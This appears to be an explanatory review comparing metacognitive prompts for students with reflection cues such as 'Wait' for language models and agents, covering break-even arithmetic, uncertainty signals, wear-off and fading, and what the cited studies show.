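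### Adapting prompts to the learner

In *Adaptive metacognitive prompting in young learners and the role of prior performance*, Pape and Thomas (2025) report on the 72 sixth-graders whose adaptive prompts raised their self-reported regulation but not their scores. The pupils studied English with software that recorded which tasks they got wrong. Prompts asked them to choose a goal, rank three topics and reflect on their progress, and a planner recommended tasks on the topics where they had done badly.

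Prompted pupils scored lower than the others on both final tests, by 0.26 and 0.21 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. On one test, where pupils wrote an email using what they had learned, the effect depended on their earlier English grades, but in the opposite direction to prediction 3. Among roughly the weakest quarter, the prompts lowered scores significantly. Pape and Thomas's analysis doesn't establish their suggestion that strong pupils benefited, because the benefit would become significant only above a grade of 7.89, and the scale ends at 6.

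The evidence that the prompts harmed weak pupils is tentative. Pape and Thomas looked for this harm after finding no overall effect, and neither prior knowledge nor self-regulation skill changed the effect in the same way. Prompted pupils also completed less of the unit, 86% against 98%, so they may have scored lower because they covered less material. No group received fixed prompts, so the trial can't show whether adapting them made any difference.

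The earlier trials that Pape and Thomas review had mixed results. In a 2019 trial by Kautzmann and Jaques, an animated character adjusted its prompts to a running estimate of each eighth-grader's knowledge and checked whether the student had followed them. Both monitoring and performance improved. Van Dijk and colleagues found in 2016 that high-ability children used prompts while others rarely did, which would help explain why weak pupils often gain little. Dörrenbächer and Perels, also in 2016, found that students with moderate self-regulation skills benefited more than those with low or high skills, as predictions 1 and 3 together imply.

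### The break-even rule

With models, a reversal can arise without any mental load. Let p be a model's accuracy before the cue, r the correction rate and c the corruption rate. The cue raises accuracy if it fixes more answers than it spoils, which means (1 − p)r must be larger than pc. Rearranging gives the break-even rule:

the cue pays only if p < r ÷ (r + c)

If a cue fixes 20% of wrong answers and makes 10% of right ones wrong, a model that starts at 40% accuracy rises to 48%, while one that starts at 80% falls to 76%. The cue helps only if the model's starting accuracy is below 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 67%. Similar arithmetic could explain part of the expertise reversal in people when they revise finished answers.

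We can apply the rule to real cues using data from d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026). They trained three models with reinforcement learning and had them answer 500 competition problems many times, at different stages of training. They then queried each model again with an added cue, "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The rates and thresholds below follow from their counts of wrong answers fixed and right answers spoiled.

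| Model | Accuracy before | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Threshold | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 23% | 23% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 34% | 17% | 67% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 22% | 37% | 37% | 40% |

Both Qwen models started below their thresholds and gained accuracy, while Llama started above its own and lost accuracy. The stronger Qwen model had better rates than the weaker one, the opposite of what we would expect if cues hurt skilled models the way they are supposed to hurt skilled learners. Llama started below Qwen2.5-7B but still lost accuracy, because it abandoned more than a third of its right answers. An engineer therefore can't decide whether to cue from initial accuracy alone, and has to measure both rates for her own model and cue.

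The threshold also depends on the task. On cryptic crossword clues, the smallest model fixed 7% of its wrong answers and changed 62% of its right ones to wrong, which puts the threshold at about 10%. Its accuracy before the cue was 9.7%, just under the threshold, and the cue raised it by less than half a percentage point.

These studies compare a cued second pass with the first pass, not with an uncued second pass, so some of the gain may come from the second pass itself rather than the cue.

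### Cueing when the model is uncertain

The rule applies to single answers as well as whole tests. If an engineer could estimate the probability that a particular answer is right, she could cue the model only when that probability is below the threshold. One candidate for such an estimate is entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

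Here pᵢ is the probability that token i comes next. Entropy is zero when one token has probability 1, and 0.69 when two tokens each have probability 0.5. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro averaged the entropy over each response.

The first analysis covered changes of mind that models made without a cue. GPT-4o identified these in more than a million reasoning traces, counting a change only if the model both signalled it, for example with "wait", and revised its approach. About 6% of traces contained one. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 14% of answers right when it changed its approach and 33% when it didn't. Models probably change approach more often on hard problems, which could explain some of this gap, but a gap of about 8 points remained between answers to the same problem. Even among the fifth of responses with the highest entropy, where the model was most uncertain, those with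 a change of approach were 7 points less accurate.

The added cue helped more when entropy was high, raising accuracy on the mathematics problems by 15.4 points in the most uncertain fifth of responses and by 5.8 points in the rest. The break-even arithmetic accounts for most of this difference without assuming that reflection works better under uncertainty. The uncertain responses started at 20% accuracy and the others at 36%. If the correction and corruption rates in the table applied equally to both groups, the expected gains would be 14.2 and 6.7 points.

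Further analyses in the same paper gave mixed results on whether entropy helps predict a right answer after the cue, once they adjusted for whether the first answer was right. With three other cues, each tried on 500 problems, the odds of a right answer more than doubled with each standard deviation rise in entropy. A much larger analysis found no clear relationship for either Qwen model and a slightly negative one for Llama.

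If accuracy were the only goal, cueing only the most uncertain fifth of responses would also have been a mistake here. It would have raised overall accuracy by about 3 points, compared with nearly 8 for cueing everything, because both the uncertain responses and the rest were below the 51% threshold and gained from the cue. Selective cueing saves computing time, but it is more accurate than cueing everything only when some of the answers it leaves alone are above the threshold.

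### More and less reflection in the same model

Deciding when to cue is complicated because many current models already check their work constantly. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ReflCtrl*, varied how much a single model checked its work. Like Zhu and colleagues, they pushed the model's activations along a direction associated with reflection, in this case towards or away from reflection at the start of each new paragraph. The model answered the same questions each time, so differences in question difficulty couldn't explain the results. The table shows accuracy on 500 competition problems.

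| Model | Much less reflection | Unchanged | More reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 82.1% | 86.0% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 89.2% | 91.4% | 91.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.7% | 93.1% | 93.1% |

Reducing reflection hurt the weakest model most, and increasing it helped that model most, as prediction 3 implies. But the results support only the milder form of expertise reversal, in which extra guidance stops helping experts but doesn't harm them. With extra reflection, the strongest model used a third more tokens and did no better or worse. On easier school problems, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote nearly three times as much and lost only 0.3 points. An inserted "Wait" could still do more harm, because it interrupts the model instead of pushing its activations towards reflection.

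Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, help explain why extra checking does so little. They had GPT-5 label the steps in traces from four reasoning models. Reflective steps often made up about a third of a trace. In Qwen3-8B's traces, between 40% and 58% of these steps rechecked an earlier result, and across the four problem sets about 85% to 95% of rechecks confirmed it. A check that confirms a right result can still be worthwhile, since the model can't know the outcome beforehand. But if a model already makes dozens of such checks, one more prompted by an engineer is unlikely to catch an error.

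Long and colleagues therefore built a cue that discourages reflection. They collected past rechecks by the same model and labelled each by whether it had found an error. When the model starts a new recheck, the software looks up similar ones and, if most of them found no error, inserts a short text telling the model to move on. This cut token use by up to 20.3% while accuracy stayed about the same. The method relies on how often similar rechecks have found errors, so it doesn't need the model to judge its own uncertainty well.

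Fan and colleagues, whose method CyclicReflex makes words such as "wait" alternately more and less likely, found that both too much and too little reflection lower performance. They compare the amount of reflection to the step size in an optimisation procedure, which can overshoot if its steps are too large and stall if they are too small. CyclicReflex did better than ordinary generation in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Alternating avoids a constant push in either direction, but the schedule depends only on the position in the text, so it can't respond to a particular mistake. On the jacket problem, it might encourage a "wait" just before or just after the model nets the percentages.

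### How signals of difficulty fail

A more targeted method needs a signal that separates wrong answers from right ones. How good the signal has to be follows from the break-even rule. Suppose it flags a share s of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones, and the engineer cues only the flagged answers. If the cue works equally well on flagged and unflagged answers,

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × s × r − p × f × c

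At the earlier rates, where the cue corrects 20% of wrong answers and makes 10% of right ones wrong, cueing every answer reduces a model's accuracy from 80% to 76%. Cueing only flagged answers raises accuracy by 0.8 points if the signal flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and by 4 points if the signal is perfect. For this model, cueing flagged answers improves accuracy only if the signal is more than twice as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one.

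The signals available for deciding when to cue a model are often inadequate. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026), Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues tested five of them on programs written by three small models. Average entropy's correlation with correctness was only −0.22 to −0.42. For two of the models, stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether the program worked. Averaging entropy over several rewordings of the task did better for two models but failed completely for the third. A small classifier using the model's internal activations had correlations between −0.20 and −0.48.

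The fifth signal was the share of several sampled programs that passed the tests, and its correlation with correctness was about 0.8 for two of the models. But it takes a lot of compute, and it uses the same kind of information as the final score, so an engineer who can run the tests can check the program directly instead of predicting whether it is right.

Rakasi and colleagues then used the internal classifier to decide when a model should rewrite its program. This lowered accuracy by 3 to 10 points in five of six comparisons. The exception, as the break-even rule would suggest, was the model with the lowest initial accuracy (18%). When failed tests triggered the rewriting instead, accuracy rose by 6 to 26 points in all six comparisons. In that condition the software kept every program that passed, so the corruption rate was zero and the threshold was 100%. However, the same tests determined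 the score, so the method had the same advantage as early self-correction studies that used an answer key.

Half of these comparisons used only 31 problems, so a loss of 3 points in them amounts to a single program. The models also rewrote their programs rather than reflecting on them, so the results are better evidence about the signals than about cues.

Another way to use uncertainty is to look for sudden changes within a response. Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time*, point out that a fixed entropy threshold doesn't transfer between models, because some models have higher entropy than others even on the same task. Their software intervenes when the entropy of the next token is far above its recent level:

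H > recent average + 4 × recent standard deviation

The average and standard deviation cover the last 25 tokens. At such a point, the software makes a small temporary adjustment to the model's activations to make the next token more certain while staying consistent with the text so far. The adjustment inserts no words, so it isn't strictly a reflection cue, but it does test whether uncertainty is a good guide to timing.

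On the 2024 competition problems, the software raised accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points in four models, while asking the models to critique and revise complete drafts raised it by at most 2.7. The strongest model, Qwen3-32B, still gained 6 points, from 76.7% to 82.7%, so there was no sign of expertise reversal. One possible reason is that the software intervenes before the model has settled on an answer, when there is less correct work to damage. But the two methods also differ in what they do, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from timing.

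*Reflective Confidence* (2025) uses a similar signal to trigger something closer to a cue. When a model's confidence in its recent tokens drops, the software starts a reflection, whereas some other methods abandon the attempt.

No method based on uncertainty can catch a mistake that the model makes confidently. A model that has learned to combine percentage changes by adding and subtracting them may write "25% off and 10% on makes 15% off" with very low entropy. Entropy might spike only later, at a harmless choice between "so" and "therefore".

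A classifier based on internal activations might detect such mistakes, but how well it works depends on the model. Yan and colleagues trained one to tell right answers from wrong ones at the end of the reasoning trace. Given one right and one wrong answer, it ranked them correctly 85% of the time for their 14-billion-parameter model and 77% for the 8-billion-parameter one. For QwQ-32B, the model that most needed protection from unnecessary cues, the figure was only 56%, where guessing would give 50%. Jeon and colleagues trained a gate to choose which solutions to redo, and it did much better, but on sets of problems where most solutions were wrong or unfinished.

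| Signal | How it fails |
|---|---|
| Average entropy of the response | Misses confident mistakes and overlaps heavily between right and wrong answers |
| Sudden rise in entropy | Marks a hard choice, whether or not the model chooses wrongly |
| Confidence the model states | Says almost nothing about correctness in some small models |
| Classifier on internal activations | Ranges from good to near chance, and needs labelled answers |
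| How often the model reflects | Can be higher on easier problems |
| Failed tests | Needs tests, and misses errors they don't cover |

How often a model reflects is easy to measure, for example by counting the word "wait", but a count that works within one set of problems may mislead on another. Yan and colleagues found that harder questions usually provoke more reflection. Yet all four models that Long and colleagues studied had the highest share of reflective steps on a set of problems easier than those from the two recent competitions.

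### Reminders for agents

Timing may matter more for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running commands or using other software. An agent can read a requirement early and violate it many steps later. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a second model alongside the agent to keep notes on requirements, facts and failed attempts. Before each step, the second model either sent the agent a short reminder or sent nothing. In one airline task, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the records showed an ordinary member. Without reminders, the agent paid compensation based on the claim. When reminders were used, the second model told the agent to rely on the verified records.

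Unlike "Wait" or a teacher's metacognitive prompt, such a reminder contains facts about the task. But those facts were already in the agent's history, and the agent wasn't using them, much like a learner with a production deficiency.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the reminders, and the weaker of two agents gained more from them:

| Agent | Command-line tasks | Customer-service tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% → 45.9% | 55.0% → 61.8% |
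| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% → 45.9% | 66.2% → 68.7% |

This fits prediction 3, but Sonnet got its reminders from a stronger model, while Opus got them from a copy of itself, so Sonnet may have gained more because its helper had better judgement. There were only 85 command-line tasks, and Opus's gain on them amounts to two tasks.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether silence helped, by making the second model write a reminder at every step. Sonnet then solved 61.5% of the customer-service tasks, compared with 61.2% with selective reminders, a difference of one task in 278. With selective reminders, it solved more of the airline tasks (39 of 50, compared with 36) but slightly fewer of the other two kinds. Wu and colleagues conclude that selective reminders give more balanced results, but the figures don't show that silence improves performance, and its clearer benefit is that the agent has less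 to read.

Which model decides when to intervene may matter more. When a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrote the reminders without special training, a larger Qwen agent solved 54 practice tasks, compared with 56 without reminders. After the smaller model was trained in when to send reminders and what to write in them, the agent solved 58. These differences are small, but they agree with the results on programs, where a poor signal was worse than none.

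## Repeating the cue and withdrawing it

Prediction 5 was that an unchanged cue loses its effect over time. This wear-off differs from fading, in which a teacher deliberately withdraws prompts as students improve. The goal of fading is a lasting skill that students keep using without prompts. Wear-off and a lasting skill are easy to confuse because further prompts add nothing in either case. Prompted students may also stop doing better than unprompted ones because the unprompted students have picked up the strategies on their own.

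### A term of weekly prompts

The main evidence that prompts wear off is the seminar study by Nückles and colleagues, in which prompted students lost their early lead. They randomly assigned 50 first-semester psychology students to two parallel courses with the same lecturer. The students wrote twelve weekly journal entries. One course got the same six questions every week, three cognitive and three metacognitive, and the other got only a general instruction.

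In a second experiment, students in one course got the six questions all term, while students in another had them gradually withdrawn. Students in a third course, with a different lecturer, kept no journals. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 6, with arrows running from earlier journal entries to later ones.

| Course | Test at mid-term | Test at end of term | Cognitive strategies | Metacognitive strategies |
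|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, prompts | 3.95 | 3.51 | 4.00 → 3.78 | 2.68 → 1.63 |
| First experiment, no prompts | 3.55 | 3.56 | 3.70 → 3.90 | 2.19 → 1.68 |
| Second experiment, faded prompts | 3.61 | 3.31 | 3.51 → 3.86 | 2.32 → 1.93 |
| Second experiment, permanent prompts | 3.56 | 2.76 | 3.53 → 3.34 | 1.90 → 1.70 |
| Second experiment, no journal | 2.99 | 2.95 | – | – |

The test scores from the first experiment are weak evidence on their own. With 25 students in each course, chance could easily have produced the 0.40-point lead at mid-term. The change in the lead between the two tests was only just statistically significant. The tests also covered different topics, so a harder second test may explain some of the prompted students' decline.

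The journals are more informative. Unprompted students used more cognitive strategies as the term went on, so part of the change came from their catching up. But prompted students also used fewer, and their metacognitive strategies fell most, to 1.63 on a scale where 1 means the strategy is absent. They still saw "Which main points haven't I understood yet?" every week, but by then they monitored their understanding no more than students who had never seen the question. This decline is wear-off in the strict sense, and rushing doesn't explain it, since prompted students still spent about 69 minutes on each entry, compared with 66 minutes in the other course.

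Nückles and colleagues attribute the decline to expertise reversal, meaning that the questions hindered students once they knew how to write a journal. Nückles, Hübner and Renkl (2006) put more weight on resentment in their first report of the experiment, *The Pitfalls of Overprompting in Writing-to-Learn*, writing that the students "apparently felt more and more restricted and controlled". The prompted students' ratings of their own effort fell from 4.43 to 3.38 on a seven-point scale, while the other students' ratings fell from 4.44 to 4.01. Either explanation fits the first experiment, which didn't measure mental load.

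### Withdrawing prompts as students improve

The second experiment tested fading. Every student in the fading course got all six questions for the first four entries. Before entries 5, 7, 9 and 11, the researchers checked how well the student had used each strategy in the previous two entries, and applied this rule:

drop the question if (rating of one entry + rating of the next) ÷ 2 ≥ 4.5

A student who scored 4 and then 5 for finding her own examples would stop getting the question about examples for the rest of the term but would still get the others. The researchers chose 4.5 because most students in the first experiment had reached that level with some practice.

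At the end of the term, students in the fading course averaged 3.31 and those in the course with permanent prompts 2.76, a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation. But 7 of the 20 students in the fading course and 5 of the 25 in the other missed the last test. By a rough calculation, a difference this large between groups of 13 and 20 would arise by chance about 7% of the time if fading had no effect. The students who took the test may also have been more motivated than those who missed it.

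The motivation results suggest that resentment alone doesn't explain why the students with permanent prompts learned less. Interest in the journals fell in both courses, and these students reported at least as much effort as the others.

The experiment provides little evidence about fading metacognitive questions. The average metacognitive rating in the fading course was only 2.32 before any questions were removed. Few students are likely to have reached 4.5 on those strategies, so most probably kept the monitoring questions until the end. Monitoring declined anyway, as it did in every course that kept journals. Nückles and colleagues suggest that students find it laborious and unrewarding to keep questioning their own understanding.

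Both experiments also assigned students at random but gave everyone in a course the same type of prompting. A lively seminar group, or a few students who complained about the journals, could have affected a whole course. The statistical tests treat the students as independent, so they overstate how certain the results are. It is safer to think of each experiment as a comparison between a few courses.

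### Trials in which the prompts did not wear off

Prompts had the opposite pattern in online training, where their benefit grew as the training went on. Sitzmann, Bell and colleagues (2009) ran one study at work and another in a laboratory for *A multilevel analysis of the effect of prompting self-regulation in technology-delivered instruction*. At work, trainees who got prompts gradually improved their knowledge, while the scores of those without prompts declined. In the laboratory, prompted trainees held steady on basic tasks and improved on strategic ones, while the performance of unprompted trainees again declined.

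On basic tasks, it also grew more for trainees with higher cognitive ability, and on strategic tasks, for those more confident that they could do the task. This goes against predictions 3 and 5, but agrees with the idea behind prediction 1 that a prompt works only if the skill it is meant to trigger is already there.

Sitzmann and Ely (2010), in *Sometimes You Need a Reminder*, found that prompting people throughout a training programme increased learning and reduced the number who dropped out. Time spent on the training accounted statistically for the whole effect on learning. In the seminar study, by contrast, prompted and unprompted students spent about the same time on each entry. The results may differ because a prompt can keep people working long after they have stopped learning anything from it about how to work. But Sitzmann and Ely did not randomly assign time spent on the training,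 so the extra time may not have caused the extra learning.

A 2024 trial came closest to repeating the seminar study. It followed 74 future teachers who kept weekly journals for eight weeks, with prompts much like those Nückles and colleagues had used. All the students got prompts in the first four-week unit, and about half kept getting them in the second. Unlike in the earlier experiments, students within a single course were randomly assigned to keep or lose their prompts.

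Continued prompting made no detectable difference. The average grade in the second exam was 2.41 with prompts and 2.50 without, on a scale where 1 is best. Both groups used about as many cognitive strategies in their journals as before and reported using fewer strategies when they studied for the exam. The groups, of 40 and 34, were too small to rule out a moderate benefit or a small harm, but harm as large as the difference in the fading experiment is unlikely.

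This result could mean that the students who lost their prompts had learned to use the strategies without reminders, or that the students who kept their prompts had stopped paying attention to them. A group that never got prompts would have helped to separate these explanations, but the researchers thought it unfair to withhold help from students whose exam results counted. Some students may also have talked to each other about the questions.

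For learners, then, a prompt can wear off, but time alone does not cause this. The clearest case is the metacognitive half of a set of questions that students answered weekly for a term.

### Why a model can't tire of a cue

Repeated prompts can bore students, make them resentful or give them practice, and all three effects depend on the student changing. A language model in ordinary use doesn't change in this way because its parameters stay fixed from one conversation to the next. If an engineer adds "Check your last step" to every new chat, the model won't get used to the cue or become better at checking through repetition.

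Developers can break this rule by training the model further, which changes its weights. They can also add a memory feature, which copies notes from old conversations into the context of new ones as text.

By the third "Wait" in a single conversation, the context contains the first two and everything the model wrote after them. If a repeated cue wears off in a model, this earlier text has to be the cause.

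### Gains that shrink without any wear-off

Muennighoff and colleagues, who introduced budget forcing, stopped their model from ending its reasoning two, four or six times, appending "Wait" each time. On the 30 competition problems from 2024, accuracy rose from 50.0% without the cue to at most 56.7%, a gain of two problems, and the gains had levelled off by the sixth "Wait". On 198 doctoral-level science questions, budget forcing raised accuracy from 56.6% to 59.6%. Forcing the model to continue too often could also trap it in repetitive loops. With other models, as described earlier, appending "Wait" up to 20 times made answers less accurate.

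It's tempting to read the plateau as wear-off, but a cue that never weakens would produce one too. Suppose that each "Wait" corrects a share r of the wrong answers and makes a share c of the right ones wrong, and that these rates stay the same however often the engineer repeats it. If aₙ is the accuracy after n cues, then

aₙ₊₁ = (1 − c) × aₙ + r × (1 − aₙ)

Applying this n times gives

aₙ = L + (a₀ − L) × (1 − r − c)ⁿ, where L = r ÷ (r + c)

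The limit L equals the break-even threshold for a single cue. With the rates used earlier, a correction rate of 20% and a corruption rate of 10%, L is about 67%. A model that starts at 40% accuracy reaches 48% after one cue, 54% after two, 58% after three and 64% after six. Each gain is only 70% of the one before, although the correction and corruption rates stay the same. A model that starts at 80% falls towards the same 67%, so each repeat lowers its accuracy further.

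Mistakes also differ in how hard they are to fix. The first cue corrects the easy ones and leaves the hard ones for the second, so the correction rate falls even if the second cue would have worked just as well on the same mistakes. To demonstrate wear-off, an engineer would have to compare early and late cues on equally difficult mistakes. The results that Muennighoff and colleagues report don't allow that comparison, and a difference of two problems out of 30 is too small to support much of a conclusion anyway.

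### Later checks in the same trace

Reasoning models often write several solutions to a problem in a single trace, without any cue. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the first solution with the later ones on problems from a 2025 competition, excluding cases in which both were right. In the remaining cases for Qwen3-8B, the first solution was right and the later ones wrong 15.5% of the time, the reverse happened 5.4% of the time, and all the solutions were wrong 79.1% of the time. When the first solution was wrong, the later ones were therefore right only about 6% of the time.

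The frequency of reflection in Qwen3-8B's traces also fell by 62.5% from the first solution to the last. When the model did start to reflect, it more often broke off and returned to its reasoning, and the problems it noticed were more superficial.

In the part of the study closest to a reflection cue, Jiang and colleagues inserted text telling the model that it had made an error. They varied where they inserted the text, but the error was always from early in the trace.

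| When the text came | Real correction | Surface correction | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the first solution | 67.1% | 32.4% | 0.5% |
| During later solutions | 4.7% | 64.2% | 31.1% |

In a surface correction, the model changed some wording but kept reasoning from the same mistake. By the last solution, almost every response was a surface correction.

Each cue was about an old mistake, so by the time a later cue arrived, the model had more work to undo that depended on that mistake. The drop from 67.1% to 4.7% therefore doesn't show that a repeated cue wears off. Jiang and colleagues found that one early error produces others. When they corrected only a later error, the early one kept producing new ones, while correcting the early error slowed the growth considerably. In the jacket problem, "25% off and 10% on makes 15% off" is the early error, and "15% of 80 is 12" follows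 from it. If a cue arrives after the model has used the 15% in three solutions, the model has much more to correct than if the cue arrives in the next sentence.

Selection is also a problem, because a trace contains a fourth or fifth solution only if the model kept generating that long, which it probably does more often on hard problems. Still, the results favour cueing early over cueing repeatedly. Jiang and colleagues used the same idea to build a method that intervenes at risky points in the first solution and discards the later ones. It raised accuracy by up to 19.0% and used 37.7% to 70.4% fewer tokens than the methods they compared it with.

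### How a repeated mistake gains strength

One reason why late cues fail may be that models tend to copy what is already in their context. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this in small agents that use software tools. When a command fails, the software normally adds both the command and the error message to the context, on the assumption that the model will learn from them. Gumaan measured how the failure changed the model's probability of writing the same command again:

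change = log p(command | context with the failure) − log p(command | context before it)

After the error message, the log probability of the failed command rose in all six models tested, when it should have fallen. The average increase was 17.4 for a whole command, or about 1 per token. These are natural logarithms, so an increase of 1 multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Among four possible commands, the failed one's share of the probability rose from 6% to 54%.

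Repeated failures made this worse in the two models on which Gumaan tested them. A second identical failure raised the figure by a further 3.3, making the command about 28 times as likely as after the first. A third failure added another 0.7.

To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral "Call recorded." The command was still much more likely than before, and its mere presence in the context accounted for 83% of the effect. Telling the model not to repeat failed commands made no detectable difference.

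Reflection cues may run into the same difficulty. Suppose a model has written "so the price is 68" and the software appends "Wait". If the model checks badly and writes 68 again, the context contains the wrong price twice by the time the next "Wait" is added. On this account, each failed check makes the mistake harder to correct, even though the cue itself doesn't weaken.

Deleting the mistake isn't enough by itself. Gumaan also let one of the models work freely on 24 tasks and counted how many of its failed commands exactly repeated earlier failures.

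| What the software did after a failure | Exact repeats among failed commands |
|---|---|
| Kept the command and the error message | 31% |
| Deleted both | 80% |
| Replaced the command with a short description of the failure | 16% |
| Kept both, but blocked the model from writing the command again | 8% |

Deletion was the worst choice because it restored the context that had led to the mistake. The software always picked the most probable token, so the model made the same mistake again. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities would have made the repeats less exact. Gumaan concludes that the context has to change after a failure, and that the change must be something other than the failed command. The turn injection that Jeon and colleagues tested meets both conditions because it cuts off the end of the solution and adds a new user message.

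These results may not apply to large models. The biggest model Gumaan tested had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the effect was smaller in the larger models of each family. The tests also concerned failed commands, not reflection cues. Fewer repeats did not lead to more completed tasks. Blocking repeats left the success rate at 42%, and replacing the command with a description lowered it to 33%, a difference that could be due to chance.

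### When shorter checks are a good sign

Earlier text can also save a model work. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, had agents move files between two folders without touching any that were locked. From time to time, the system displayed a notice that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked or unlocked, so the agent had to work this out from the history. The agent could reason before each command, and the software either kept this reasoning in context for later turns or removed it.

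When the software kept the earlier reasoning, Qwen3-8B wrote about 3,600 characters of new reasoning per turn instead of 8,300. The share of its attempts to move or delete a file that broke the rule was about the same, 1.4% compared with 1.9%. With no reasoning at all, the share was 22.8%. The agent seems to have been reusing conclusions it had already reached, so the shorter reasoning alone would have been weak evidence that it was checking less. In episodes twice as long, keeping the earlier reasoning reduced the share of attempts that broke the rule from 4.6% to 1.7%.

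Old conclusions can go out of date, however. Mouseli and Moayedi looked at 75 cases in which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked before a later event locked it. Without new reasoning, the agent moved the file in 31 cases when it could see its notes and in 10 when it couldn't. When it could see its notes but also reasoned again, it moved the file in 21. So an agent has to check again after something changes, even if its last check was correct.

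Another part of the study gives the best evidence that a standing instruction can become less effective within one context. In these runs, the researchers wrote the whole history as plain text, without the markers that set reasoning apart in a chat. The opening instructions asked for reasoning before every command, and a short example showed how. The table compares histories that included the agent's earlier reasoning with histories that showed only its commands.

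| Model | Earlier reasoning | Turns with almost no reasoning | Attempts that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before later training | Removed | 82% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before later training | Kept | 16% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Removed | 87% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Kept | 13% | 7.6% |

The instruction was the same in every run. The models mostly ignored it and wrote another bare command when the history contained only bare commands, but they kept reasoning when the history contained reasoning. In the chat format, they reasoned on every turn whatever the history contained, probably because the format itself provides a place for reasoning.

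This looks like the students' neglect of a weekly question, but it has a different cause, which an engineer can control. A model continues patterns in its context, so if she removes its earlier checks to save space, it may stop checking. The same tendency could make fading possible. She might cue the model on its first few tasks, leave the resulting checks in the context as examples, and then stop cueing. Those checks would have to be real, since a model can copy an empty check as easily as a useful one.

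### Training as the counterpart of a lasting skill

Examples in the context disappear when the conversation ends. For a model to keep checking in new conversations without a cue, as a student does once she has learned to ask herself the question, its weights have to change. Tsui's experiment with Llama-3.1-8B showed that training on traces that contain corrections can do this. The habit carried over even to mathematics, which hardly featured in the training examples. Teachers hope to build this kind of general habit when they fade prompts.

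An engineer could also train a model to make the check that a particular cue prompts, even when the cue is absent. She would give the model the cue on many problems, keep the traces in which the check led from a wrong answer to a right one, delete the cue from them and train the model on the result. She should include traces in which the model checked a right answer and kept it, or she might teach the model to change its answers whenever it checks them.

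Under the fading rule in the journal experiment, Nückles and colleagues dropped a question once the student used the strategy well enough. An engineer can similarly drop a cue once the model does about as well without it, as Qwen3-14B did in Tsui's tests when its reasoning was switched on. Nückles and colleagues rated each strategy while the prompt for it was still there, so a student could lose a question before she was able to manage without it. An engineer can avoid this by running the same problem with and without the cue and comparing the results.

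Training has to be repeated for each model, and it can change both how often a model needs a cue and how it responds to one. An engineer who retrains a model should therefore remeasure the correction and corruption rates before reusing an old cue.

### An experiment that would test for wear-off

The students in the seminar received the same cue repeatedly across many separate tasks, but none of these studies repeats an unchanged cue that way in one long context. Muennighoff and colleagues repeated "Wait" on a single problem. Jiang and colleagues varied when a cue appeared, Gumaan repeated failures, and Mouseli and Moayedi varied what stayed in the history.

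The missing experiment would be fairly inexpensive to run. A model could solve 40 short problems like the jacket problem in one conversation, in random order so that the late problems are no harder than the early ones. Half the solutions would contain a planted mistake, and the rest would be correct. After each solution, the software would add the same message, "Check your last step", and record whether the model fixed the mistake or changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

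Four versions would be enough to interpret the result:

| Version | What it controls for |
|---|---|
| Same cue after every problem, history kept | The test itself |
| Same cue after every problem, history cleared each time | Differences between early and late problems |
| "Again, briefly" after every problem, history kept | A general decline in long conversations |
| Same cue for 20 problems and then none, history kept | Whether checking continues once the cue stops |

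If the cue wears off, the correction rate should fall during the first version and stay level in the second. It should also fall further in the first version than in the third, since models may get worse at everything as a conversation grows. To detect a fall from 50% to 40% between the first ten problems and the last ten, the engineer would need about 400 planted mistakes at each end. With five mistakes in every ten problems, that means somewhat more than 80 conversations, because answers in the same conversation aren't independent.

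She could then vary how often the earlier checks had found mistakes. In one set of conversations, the first 20 solutions would all be right, so the checks would find nothing. In another, half of the solutions would contain mistakes that the model had corrected. If models continue the patterns in their context, as they did in the file-moving task, the cue should lose its effect faster in the first set. Rewording the cue would then do little to restore its effect, because the 20 checks that found nothing would still be in the context.

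## Telling real revision from the appearance of it

Prediction 4 was that many recipients will appear to reflect without examining or changing anything. Counting the word "wait" can't test this, because an empty check and a real one can begin with the same words. In the jacket problem, a model might write "Wait, let me double-check. Yes, $68 is right." It may have redone the sum and repeated its mistake, or it may have written the sentence without redoing anything. Researchers who study students likewise can't tell from a ticked box whether a student actually reflected.

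### What students did with their prompts

In 2013 Bannert and Mengelkamp reported that several kinds of metacognitive prompt raised scores by 0.42 to 0.59 standard deviations on transfer questions, which ask students to apply what they learned to new problems. The scores rose even though many students didn't follow the prompts well. In a 2015 experiment by Bannert and colleagues, just under half of the prompted students used the prompts as intended, and those students did better on transfer questions. They may have been stronger students anyway, since researchers can't randomly assign compliance.

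Engelmann, Bannert and Melzner (2021), in *Do self-created metacognitive prompts promote short- and long-term effects*, tried to improve compliance by letting students write their own prompts. Before a 40-minute session on operant conditioning (learning through reward and punishment), 28 students listed activities such as "I reflect on previous content" and chose when a window would show them the list. Another 29 got no prompts. The prompts had no clear effect overall. Prompted students spent more of their time on relevant pages but did not score detectably higher on tests of recall, comprehension or transfer.

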